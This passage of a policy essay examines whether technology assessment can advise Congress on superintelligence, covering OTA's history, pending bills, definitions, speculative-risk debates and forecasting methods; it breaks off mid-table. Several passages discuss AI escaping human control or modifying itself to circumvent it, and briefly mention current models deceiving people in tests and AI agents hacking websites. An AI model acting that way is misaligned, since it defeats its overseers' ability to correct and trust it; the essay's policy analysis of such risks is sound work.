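# Can Technology Assessment Judge Superintelligence? Speculative Risk, Divided Experts and Advice to Legislators

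## What technology assessment does and what a superintelligence vote would ask of it

Technology assessment is the practice of telling a legislature what a technology does now, what it may do later and how lawmakers could respond, without telling them how to vote. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes and assesses technologies for the US Congress, defines it as a thorough and balanced analysis of how a technological innovation interacts with society, the environment and the economy, and of the present and foreseen consequences. The definition covers direct interactions as well as indirect and delayed ones, which are harder to assess. Someone assessing the car in 1910, for example, would have had to consider suburbs, road deaths and oil imports as well as whether the brakes worked.

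Superintelligence is AI that exceeds human ability across most cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places it one step past artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals human reasoning. Its advocates hope for faster progress in medicine and science. Its critics fear that a system able to out-plan its overseers could evade correction, perhaps while improving its own design, and that people would get no second chance. The word's meaning is also shifting. In September 2026 President Trump said he would call AI in general "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. Readers of official documents on the subject therefore have to check which meaning is intended.

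### An office that Congress founded and then stopped funding

In the 1960s federal research spending was climbing, and the congressional committees overseeing it got their technical advice from executive branch experts who would also be spending the money. Representatives Emilio Daddario, a Democrat, and Charles Mosher, a Republican, wanted Congress to have its own advisers. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026) recounts how they spent years building support for what became the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly by party, governed the office, which worked at the request of congressional committees.

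OTA was slow to gain trust. By 1977 the founding director had resigned, the board's Republican vice chair had quit, a newspaper columnist was accusing Senator Edward Kennedy of taking over the agency, and board members had their own aides working inside it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Demand is the Hard Part* (2026) attributes the recovery to the board no longer involving itself in hiring or the choice of advisory panels, and to John Gibbons, director from 1979, keeping out of partisan fights. OTA brought together experts and interested parties who disagreed, and its reports set out options instead of recommendations. In 1984 it refused a Pentagon request to withdraw a paper on missile defence.

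Congress defunded the office in 1995, and accounts differ on why. Cahlink (2019), in *Democrats may revive think tank that Gingrich killed*, points to the conservative wave that Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House, led into Congress. The Federation of American Scientists, which keeps OTA's archive and wants the office back, blames a lack of demand from members, too few of whom ever used it. The two explanations fit together reasonably well, because a new majority looking for cuts will find it easiest to cut an agency that most members would not miss.

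The federation's diagnosis draws on research by the science-policy scholars David Cash, William Clark and colleagues, who found that advice shapes decisions only when it is salient, credible and legitimate, and that most efforts to improve one of these qualities weaken the others. OTA had credibility and legitimacy but lacked salience, because it did not give members the answers they needed when they needed them. The same trade-off applies to any study of superintelligence, since a quick answer is likely to be thin and a careful one may arrive after the vote.

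GAO took up part of the work in 2002, starting with a study of biometrics for border security, and set up a dedicated science and technology team in 2019. GAO's *Technology Assessment Design Handbook* (2021) lists the usual aims of its studies: to describe a technology, assess its opportunities and challenges, and assess policy implications or options. The methods are expert panels, interviews, document reviews, site visits and ratings of how close a technology is to practical use. Several of these require an existing technology to examine. An assessor can visit a laboratory that trains today's models, but cannot inspect a superintelligence or rate a prototype of one.

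### What lawmakers and campaigners are asking for

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published a public statement on superintelligence. Its signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Pollsters can at least measure public support. The consensus condition is harder to apply because an assessor would have to decide which scientists count, how much agreement is "broad", and whether a consensus on safety is even possible before the system exists, and the statement does not name anyone to do this.

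Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence without waiting for a finding. The bill they unveiled on 23 September 2026 would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy it, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then have to submit plans before starting work and get the department's approval before public deployment. Penalties would run to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The sponsors also want other countries to ban superintelligence, and *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, says the United States would have to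 seek international agreements to that end.

Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced systems. Casar acknowledged that some opponents reject a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted a "more measured approach". An assessor could help with much of this, because there is some evidence on how fast foreign developers would catch up during a pause, which medical uses it would delay and whether inspectors could detect a violation. There is little evidence on whether the danger justifies the ban.

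The request closest to a commission for a technology assessment is in the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), numbered S. 2938, from the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. It would give the Energy Department 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI systems. Developers would have to take part, handing over code, training data and model weights on request, and would face fines of at least $1 million a day for refusing. Besides testing, the programme would have two advisory duties:

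- It would help Congress determine the potential for AI systems to reach superintelligence, escape human control or threaten humanity's existence.
- If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", it would draft options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures".

A detailed recommendation for federal oversight would follow within 360 days, with updates at least once a year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

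Three features of the bill would trouble an assessor of the OTA school. First, the duty to draft options on superintelligence begins when its arrival "seems likely", but the bill sets no probability for "likely" and no rule for settling disputes about it. Second, the sponsors want decisions to rest on empirical testing, but only existing systems can be tested. Third, the Energy Department would recommend options as well as describe them, and some options, such as a new office or more funding, could enlarge the department. Daddario and Mosher objected to much the same arrangement in the 1960s. In the bill's favour, the department could see model weights and training data that GAO has no comparable right to demand, and that access may justify some loss of independence.

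Without an assessor, a legislature tends to rely on whatever expert opinion is available. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), an earlier Sanders bill to halt the construction of new data centres, opens with a finding that leading experts and industry leaders have warned of catastrophic consequences. They have given those warnings, but that doesn't establish that they are right. Industry's drafts can instead make it harder to act on such warnings. *I Want My OTA* reports that lobbyists have circulated a draft that would let the government block a model only for a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of more than $1 billion in damages or of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. A harm that has never occurred would be hard to classify as imminent, however large it was.

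### The proposal for a new office, and where the bills stand

On 29 October 2026 five House members, four Democrats and the Republican Jay Obernolte, introduced H.R. 10946, which would revive OTA as the Congressional Office of Technology. The announcement from Rep. Don Beyer's office, *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), presents the new office as a source of independent expertise on technologies from AI to fusion. Will (2026), in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway*, reports that the office would have to answer questions within two weeks and that its staff could include scientists and engineers on leave from universities, industry or research groups for up to a year. The bill specifies no funding. The most recent request was for $6 million, the same sum that Cahlink reported House Democrats proposing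 in 2019.

The two-week rule looks like an answer to OTA's old problem of demand. It would suit a question such as what a given bill's computing threshold would cover, but not one about the probability of losing control of a superintelligence, because recruiting a balanced panel could alone take the full two weeks. The sponsors seem to expect this. The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Supports the Congressional Office of Technology Improvement and Enhancement Act* describes a fast track for urgent questions alongside deeper assessments of long-term ones. By its account, the office would differ from GAO, which mostly evaluates existing programmes, and from the Congressional Research Service, which must cover every legislative topic quickly.

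Visiting staff would bring current knowledge, but in AI much of that knowledge is held by people who work for the companies with the most at stake in the answer, and someone on a year's leave has an employer to return to. The *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026* (2026) proposes a more modest arrangement, in which a congressional science adviser's office would mainly refer members' questions to the experts Congress already has and do its own research only when a question fell outside those experts' remit.

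None of the three bills looks close to becoming law. S. 2938 went to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. A year later, its sponsors were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing recent incidents in which AI agents had hacked into public websites (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Neither their bill nor the proposed ban had a timetable in mid-September 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). The ban bill still had no number when its sponsors unveiled it the following week. H.R. 10946 was introduced with about two months left on the congressional calendar, and similar bills had failed to advance in earlier Congresses. Any bill this Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

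Attention has partly moved on already. On 4 December Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, counted three serious bills on frontier AI (the most capable current systems), all of them newer or revised proposals: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Such a regulator would need some account of how dangerous a model is, so the need for assessment does not depend on any one bill.

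### Risk, uncertainty and the probability of something that happens once

About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, out of a population of some 340 million. The average yearly risk is therefore about 1 in 8,500, and next year's figure will probably be close to that. In 1921, the economist Frank Knight reserved the word "risk" for cases like this, where the odds are known or can be estimated from a long record.

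Often analysts agree on what could go wrong and roughly how, but the record is too short to show how likely it is. Suppose a new type of reactor has run for 300 reactor-years without an accident. If the true accident rate were 1 per cent a year, a clean record that long would still occur about one time in twenty, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. An analyst can therefore put the rate below 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, and another 300 clean years would halve that ceiling. More evidence narrows the uncertainty because every reactor-year is a trial of the same type of reactor.

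Deep uncertainty exists when experts cannot agree on the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. This definition follows work that Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes published at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 2003. Superintelligence seems to involve all three kinds of disagreement. Experts dispute whether present methods lead to it and whether it would pursue goals of its own, their estimates of the probability of catastrophe differ more than a hundredfold, and people weigh a small chance of extinction against delayed cures in very different ways. The views that reach Congress vary even more. In September 2026 President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, while Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking in a personal capacity, called existential catastrophe the "most likely outcome" of the current path.

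People still assign probabilities to a catastrophe from superintelligence. Such an event can happen only once, so the probability cannot be a frequency and is usually read as a degree of belief. Someone who says 5 per cent would pay up to 5 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the event occurs. The bet only defines what the number means, since nobody could collect after human extinction. Degrees of belief still have to be consistent with each other. A forecaster who gives superintelligence a 30 per cent chance of arriving by 2040, and catastrophe a 10 per cent chance if it does, must put the overall chance of catastrophe at 3 per cent or more.

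The number has no decisive test. Suppose a pessimistic expert puts the probability of catastrophe by 2050 at 5 per cent, an optimistic one puts it at 0.05 per cent, and no catastrophe occurs by then. The optimist had given that outcome a probability of 99.95 per cent and the pessimist 95 per cent, so the evidence favours the optimist by a factor of only 1.05. An observer who had trusted the two equally should now lean towards the optimist by about 51 to 49.

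For a vote, though, the gap between them can change which option is better. Suppose a pause would remove a fifth of the danger but cause a loss equal to 0.1 per cent of what a catastrophe would destroy. Judged by expected loss alone, the pause is worth having if p × 0.2 is greater than 0.001, that is, if the probability p of catastrophe is above 0.5 per cent. The expected benefit is ten times the loss from the pause on the pessimist's figure, but only a tenth of it on the optimist's. An assessor who reported only an average of the two figures would hide what a legislator most needs to know, that the choice depends on whom to believe.

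### The steps of an assessment

GAO's handbook treats study design as iterative, and assessors do return to earlier steps, because a panel's answers may show that the opening definition was too loose to use. For superintelligence, the steps run roughly in this order.

1. Define the system, and decide whether its dangers are open to assessment at all.
2. Work out what evidence from today's models supports about systems that nobody has built.
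3. Obtain what developers know, without taking over their choice of questions and comparisons.
4. Collect experts' probabilities, and their reasons, by a fixed procedure.
5. Check how well such forecasts have done where the outcomes are known.
6. Decide how to present estimates that still disagree.
7. Write policy options that a legislator can use without first settling whose probability is right.

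## Defining the system, and deciding whether a speculative risk can be assessed

An assessor studying superintelligence needs to define it before collecting evidence, and the definition determines much of the answer. The two Senate bills and OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, all use the word differently.

S. 2938 has the most detailed definition. Under the U.S. Senate text, an AI system counts as artificial superintelligence if it has all of these characteristics, or if someone could easily modify it to have them:

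- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

The ban bill, now numbered S. 5493, covers any system that meets either of two conditions. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) lists these as exceeding human cognitive ability, or being able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, the comparison with humans covers "most domains or tasks". The looser summary from the sponsors,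 Sanders and Casar, includes any system that merely matches people across "a broad range" of tasks, which could be well under half of them.

OpenAI's definition is much stricter. Its April 2026 policy report, as summarised in *Superintelligence AI can outperform smartest humans using AI* (Tiwari, 2026), describes systems that can outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI.

### One imagined system under each definition

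Suppose testers give a future system 100 cognitive tasks, from tax law to protein design. It beats a typical professional on 80 of them, the best human on 35, and the best human with AI tools on 10. It can work for weeks on loosely specified projects without supervision. Its developer has locked its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) and denies it access to the code that trains it, so it cannot alter itself.

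| Definition | Is it superintelligence? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | No, as its developer runs it | It cannot modify itself, though an engineer might "easily" change that |
| Ban bill, human-ability clause | Yes or no | It wins most tasks against a typical professional (80) but not against the best human (35) |
| Ban bill, destruction clause | Unknown | Nobody can safely run the test |
| Sponsors' summary | Probably yes | Even 35 tasks could be "a broad range" |
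| OpenAI | No | It beats the best human with AI tools on only 10 tasks |

Much of the difference comes from which humans a system is compared with. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* argues that there is no "human level" to measure against, because people differ enormously at any given kind of mental work and because intelligence has many dimensions, which may combine differently in AI than in people. The choice of tasks matters too. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* describes systems that already outperform the smartest humans in some very hard intellectual competitions but still have serious weaknesses elsewhere. AI would therefore already meet a definition based on its best subject, but might never meet one based on its worst.

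The standard in OpenAI's definition also changes over time, because better AI tools improve the assisted humans against whom a system is judged. If those people may use the system being tested, it qualifies only once they add nothing to its work. Reaching that point would be important for the economy, but legislators could hardly use it as a statutory threshold, since the same system might pass one year and fail the next.

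A definition also depends on its purpose. Keep the Future Human cites leaked documents in which OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined artificial general intelligence as AI that would earn OpenAI $100 billion. This is a strange way to define intelligence, but it works in a contract because accountants can check whether the target has been met.

The ban bill also covers systems that fall short of superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), an opinion piece by Del Schlangen, points out that the bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, starting with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. According to Roll Call, others include deceiving humans and helping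 to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The imagined system would almost certainly have at least one of these, so its developer would be breaking the law regardless of how a court interpreted "human cognitive ability".

Schlangen argues that today's leading systems qualify too, because the sponsors said in their press release that current models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This criticism of the drafting is fair, but it may be weaker than Schlangen thinks. A court would start from the statute, and automating "the process" of AI research could mean automating the whole process, so a model that still needs human researchers would not qualify. The deception trait is harder to read narrowly, since researchers have already caught current models deceiving people in tests.

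Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure because it is neither well defined nor measurable on a single scale. They think what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. The ban bill's destruction clause in effect defines the system by its power. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that a concept can be useful without sharp boundaries. The group's example is that it may be meaningless to ask whether Mozart was smarter than Einstein, but Mozart was definitely smarter than a tree shrew, and nobody could predict much about Mozart or the shrew without knowing that.

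This seems right as a reason to discuss superintelligence. It is less helpful for drafting a criminal law, because developers would approach the legal line from below, and the first prosecutions would probably concern systems close to it. OpenAI's leaders face a similar difficulty. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets, with safeguards in place before each step up. Defining those steps requires a way to measure abilities beyond those of the best humans, and there is no agreed scale for that.

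### Danger inside the definition

The self-modification clause in S. 2938 includes risks to humanity in its definition of superintelligence, so a system that posed no such risk would not qualify under the bill, however capable it was. The definition therefore partly settles whether superintelligence is dangerous, but the words "potentially" and "could plausibly" leave room for argument about how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and whether safeguards would prevent it.

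This problem matters in practice when an assessor reports a probability. Suppose expert A sees a 40 per cent chance that AI will exceed people at most tasks by 2035, and a 25 per cent chance that such a system would threaten humanity. Expert B sees only a 10 per cent chance of AI that capable, but is certain it would threaten humanity. If the bill's other conditions are met in every case, both experts put the chance of superintelligence, as S. 2938 defines it, at 10 per cent. A legislator who saw only that figure would conclude that the experts agreed, even though A thinks highly capable AI would probably be safe and B thinks it is unlikely but would be dangerous.

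An assessor can avoid this by defining the system only by its capabilities, specifying which tasks it can do, which people it is compared with, which tools it has and how long it can work without supervision. This leaves open whether the system is dangerous. OpenAI's definition and the ban bill's human-ability clause both meet this standard. The destruction clause comes close to failing it, but passes because it describes what a system is able to do, not what it is likely to do. Several governments, for example, are able to destroy foreign cities but have no wish to.

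### Nordmann's objection to "if and then"

Even with a good definition, assessing a speculative risk may be a mistake. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher of technology, made a similar argument in "If and Then" (2007), an essay about nanotechnology and human enhancement. He noticed that ethical writing about future technologies often opened a sentence with a possibility, such as a cure for ageing, and ended it with an obligation, such as deciding now who should receive it. The writer made the problem seem urgent without giving readers any reason to believe that the possibility would become real. Nordmann also regarded ethical concern as a scarce resource and thought that remote futures drew it away from technologies that already needed attention.

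The AI version is easy to construct. If a system could redesign itself, it could outwit its overseers, so Congress must decide now how to contain it. Suppose that four things have to happen for this to end in catastrophe: developers build such a system, it acquires goals they did not intend, it evades their controls, and nobody manages to stop it afterwards. If each has even odds given the ones before, the chance of all four is one in 16, or about 6 per cent. A report with one page on the first three and 30 pages on the last would leave most readers with a much higher number in mind. (The arithmetic can mislead in the other direction as well. An author who wants a small number can keep adding steps, and may overlook other routes to the same disaster.)

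The two bills differ on this point. S. 2938 still treats superintelligence as an "if", because it calls for options only once superintelligence seems likely. The ban bill's precursor clause does not, because the words "could lead to" make a possible future system an offence now. Schlangen objects that the ban bill prohibits systems for what they could do, which is close to Nordmann's objection, applied to criminal law.

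Rebecca Roache, also a philosopher, replied in "Ethics, Speculation, and Values" (2008). She doubted that restricting debate to probable scenarios would use scarce attention any better. How much thought a question deserves depends on the value of what is at stake as well as on its probability. Thinking about unlikely futures can also help people work out what they value, and so which technologies they want to pursue. Screening out improbable scenarios also poses a practical problem, because someone has to study a scenario before anyone can say how improbable it is.

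On superintelligence, Roache seems right about whether to investigate, and Nordmann about how to report the result. Superintelligence is no longer an idle hypothetical, because large companies are openly trying to build it and there is some evidence of how they are doing. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the acceleration came from the use of AI in research. This doesn't show that superintelligence is coming, but it is much more evidence than writers on immortality had in 2007.

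The AI Futures Project disputes that speculative AI dangers have crowded out present ones. By its count, papers at major AI conferences on concerns such as bias and fairness outnumber those on catastrophic misalignment (AI pursuing goals its developers did not intend) by at least ten to one. It also compares the more than 400 people Microsoft reported in its responsible AI division in 2024 with its own rough estimate of 125 researchers working on misalignment at all companies combined. That estimate rests on a 2022 projection, but even three times as many researchers would be fewer than Microsoft reported in its division. Neither comparison covers legislators' time, which an assessment for Congress would take up.

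### Can speculative risks be set aside?

Narayanan and Kapoor want policymakers to treat the risks of superintelligence differently from better-understood ones, though they do not object to studying it. They explain the difference with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That figure reflected imprecise measurement of an asteroid that was already either on course or not, and further observations settled the matter. A 10 per cent estimate of the chance of nuclear war in the next decade is different, because the outcome depends on events that have yet to happen and more observation will probably not settle it.

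They call a risk speculative when people do not know whether the true risk is zero but further research could tell them. By this definition, the asteroid was a speculative risk, but nuclear war is not. They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the AI risks they discuss, because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may not hold for the systems developers are building.

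They doubt that anyone can put a meaningful probability on such risks, and they hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore want lawmakers to focus on resilience, the ability to cope with surprises, and to reject attempts to restrict who can build advanced AI.

The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to give speculative risks low priority, though it acknowledges that Narayanan and Kapoor do not say so explicitly. It argues that the category is incoherent, because someone with perfect foreknowledge would put the chance of nuclear war at 0 or 100 per cent, just as for the asteroid. A single unknown fact, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan, could also change the forecast drastically. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war as well. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the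 middle half of estimates for a nuclear war before 2050 ran from 16 to 40 per cent, and two groups of skilled forecasters once differed tenfold on the yearly risk of dying in one. Narayanan and Kapoor also count the erosion of social trust among AI's real risks, although nobody has a precise model of that either.

The group also argues that setting the category aside would be a mistake even if it made sense. It gives the example of a 3 March 2020 article by the economist Tyler Cowen, which described two ways of thinking about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the spread in Wuhan and expected a global pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that the world rarely changes that fast and that the forecast depended on several unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, and in the group's view governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for the assumptions to be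 confirmed.

The pandemic is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group chose it knowing how it turned out and one success cannot show how often such warnings come true. The group concedes that some other warnings did not come true, and suggests the Halley's Comet scare of 1910 as an example. Governments in 2020 could also consult the record of earlier pandemics, but there is no such record for superintelligence. The group accepts that AI is the harder case, but says the difference is one of degree.

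The asteroid is a more useful example, and it counts against setting speculative risks aside. Astronomers responded to YR4 by pointing more telescopes at it, including the James Webb Space Telescope. When research could show whether a speculative risk is real, that is a reason to do the research, and so to commission an assessment. But astronomers knew which measurements would settle the question and roughly when they could make them, whereas nobody has named an observation that would settle whether a superintelligence would act against its makers. An assessor who calls a risk speculative should therefore state what evidence would change that judgment, who could collect it and whether they could do so before the harm occurred.

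### The Collingridge dilemma

The timing of evidence is an old problem for technology assessment. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave the standard account of the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, governments can change a technology easily but cannot foresee its effects well enough to know how to change it. By the time the effects are clear, industry and daily life depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

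Leaded petrol followed this pattern. General Motors researchers discovered in 1921 that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking. Within a few years doctors were warning that it was dangerous, but in 1926 a committee appointed by the US Surgeon General found no good grounds for a ban and asked for further studies. By the 1970s the evidence of harm was much stronger, but refineries and car engines depended on the additive, and the United States did not finish removing it from fuel for road vehicles until 1996.

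In the AI dispute, each side stresses a different half of the dilemma. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the dawn of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers. They would wait until AI is much more advanced before planning for what comes after it. The AI Futures Project points to antibiotic resistance and climate change, which people now wish earlier generations had started to address sooner. It accepts that preparation becomes less effective the further off a danger is, but holds that it still has some value.

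Whether Congress can wait for clear signs of danger depends on how long before the harm they would appear. Narayanan and Kapoor say they see no need to look further ahead because they reject the idea of a sudden leap in capability. The AI Futures Project thinks AI will enter a cycle of improving itself within two to ten years. Congress could probably wait for the signs if they came 15 years before the harm, but probably not if they came one year before, since S. 2938 had still not come to a vote a year after its introduction.

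Irreversible harm makes the dilemma much worse because it rules out correcting the mistake later. Governments could still take lead out of petrol after it had done enormous damage, but nobody could undo human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose a new type of system has a 2 per cent chance of being disastrous, five years of research would have a 50 per cent chance of revealing the problem in time to prevent it, and the delay costs 1 unit. If the disaster could be repaired at a cost of 20 units, the research would save an average of 0.02 × 0.5 × 20 = 0.2 units. That is less than the cost of the delay, so it would be better to build the system and repair any damage. If the disaster were permanent and cost 1,000 units, the research would save an average of 10 units, so it would be much better to wait. If the research had no chance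 of revealing the problem, the delay would only postpone any disaster.

The case for waiting depends on what people would learn in the meantime, which an assessor can study. Some of that knowledge might come only from building more capable systems, in which case people would learn little during a complete halt. The case also requires some evidence for the probability of the loss, because otherwise a large enough imagined loss would justify delaying any technology.

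Delay can also do irreversible harm if patients die waiting for a treatment that AI would have found sooner. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct. A pause with an expiry date fits that advice better than either a permanent ban or unrestricted development, though Congress could at least repeal a ban.

### Sorting the question into its parts

Whether a speculative risk can be assessed has no single answer, because the question mixes different kinds of claims. ABC News quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who supports the ban because superintelligence "could either go extremely right or extremely wrong" and "we shouldn't be playing such games". The first remark is about what such a system could cause, while the second is a value judgement about which gambles are acceptable. Neither gives a probability or describes how close current systems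 are to superintelligence, and a legislator would want both before voting. An assessor can break down almost any argument about superintelligence in the same way.

| Kind of claim | Example | What an assessor can do |
|---|---|---|
| Present fact | Current models can automate AI research | Define "automate", then test the models and examine developers' records |
| Causal claim | A system that can modify itself could escape human control | Examine the mechanism and run experiments on existing systems, which may not carry over to later ones |
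| Forecast | Developers will build superintelligence by 2035 | Collect probabilities and reasons, and check the forecasters' records |
| Value | Even a 1 per cent chance of extinction is too high | Set out who holds the view and what follows from it, and leave the choice to legislators |

Some of the most important phrases in the bills belong in more than one row, such as "seems likely to arise" in S. 2938. Estimating how likely superintelligence is to arise is a forecast, but deciding what probability justifies starting to plan is a value judgement, because it depends on how a person weighs a false alarm against a late start. If the Energy Department did both, it would be making a political decision as part of a technical one. Congress could prevent that by writing a threshold into the bill, such as a 10 per cent chance within ten years, so that the department only had to make the forecast.

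The same sorting narrows the disagreement between the AI Futures Project and Narayanan and Kapoor. They disagree on a forecast (how soon AI will be improving itself rapidly), a causal claim (whether monitoring and other controls would be enough if a system's goals were wrong) and a value (how much proof a government needs before it restricts people's freedom). Evidence from present systems bears most directly on the causal claim and might also shift the forecast somewhat. The disagreement about values could persist however much testing is done, but both sides still favour transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers.

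## Reasoning from today's models to systems not yet built

All the evidence assessors can collect about superintelligence comes from less capable systems. They can extend a trend in capability to help estimate when a more powerful system might arrive, or build a causal model of how such a system would do harm and assign a probability to each step. Both methods rest on assumptions that assessors cannot fully check with present data.

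### Extending a trend line

The research group Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale. Epoch AI sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. One point is therefore a twentieth of the gap between those two models and has no meaning outside the index.

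Epoch based its projection on 13 "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Each had the top score when it came out, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A straight line fitted to their scores rises by about 14 points a year. The line stood at 162 on 9 June 2026, and five more months at that pace bring it to 168 on 9 November. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch refitted the line to 500 resampled versions of the data and allowed for the usual scatter of models around it. The resulting range for 9 November, about 164 to 174, should contain the next record-holder's score nine times in ten.

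Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*). Two days later, Epoch's newsletter, The Epoch Brief, reported a record score of 174 for the model. The trend line does not reach 174 until April 2027, so the model arrived about five months early, at the top of the range.

One early model doesn't prove that the pace has changed, because about one record in twenty should land above the range by chance. An assessor writing in mid-August might also have mistakenly reported a slowdown, because the record then still dated from June and was two points below the line. METR's separate estimate of faster progress at Anthropic does make acceleration look more likely.

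The larger problem is that Epoch's range allows for scatter around the trend line but not for a change in its slope, and the slope has changed before. Models without the reasoning method improved by only about 6 points a year between March 2023 and February 2025. Extending their trend to November 2026 gives about 146, which is 28 points too low and well outside that trend's range of about five points either side. A new training method could steepen the line again, and a shortage of chips or data could flatten it.

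Even a perfect projection of index scores would not give a probability of harm, because no score marks the arrival of superintelligence or the start of danger. The current projection passes 200 in early 2029, but nobody knows whether a system scoring 200 could out-plan its overseers. A high score also does not guarantee the practical ability that people associate with it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of the index.

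Harm also depends on a system's goals, who uses it and how good the defences are. Suppose the trend makes it 90 per cent likely that AI will reach some level of capability by 2030. An expert who thinks AI at that level would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe puts the risk by that route at 9 per cent, and one who thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent puts it at 0.09 per cent. Better forecasting might raise the 90 per cent to 95, but the two experts' estimates would still differ a hundredfold.

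### Building a causal model of harm

A causal risk model is meant to cover what the trend leaves out. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for capabilities, which are only the source of a risk. Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, a research group, and they adapt methods from older industries. Much of this work follows the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which broke a nuclear accident down into smaller failures, gave each a probability and combined the probabilities.

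Murray and colleagues treat risk as the product of how often someone or something sets off a chain of events, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows if it does. They have tested their six-step method in depth only on cyberattacks.

1. Choose the scenarios. Combining types of attacker, target and attack gives 560 possibilities. The modellers keep a representative few, using past attacks as a guide and dropping implausible pairings, such as amateur hackers against well-guarded defence networks.
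2. Break each scenario into links. For an attack these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each stage and the damage if every stage succeeds.
3. Estimate every link as it would be without AI, from historical frequencies and incident reports. To test whether expert review would catch mistakes here, the team falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one cybersecurity specialist. He disputed all three.
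4. Pick an indicator for each link, meaning a measurement of AI that says something about it. This is usually a benchmark, with its tasks ranked by difficulty.
5. Tie the link to the indicator. Experts say, for example, how likely a criminal group would be to produce working malware if a given task were the hardest its AI could solve. Answers at about five levels of difficulty, joined up, make a curve from benchmark performance to probability.
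6. Run a simulation. The experts give ranges as well as best guesses, so a computer draws one value for every link, calculates the result and repeats this many times.

A made-up ransomware model shows what comes out.

| Link | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 50 | 50 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance of getting into the network | 30% | 40% |
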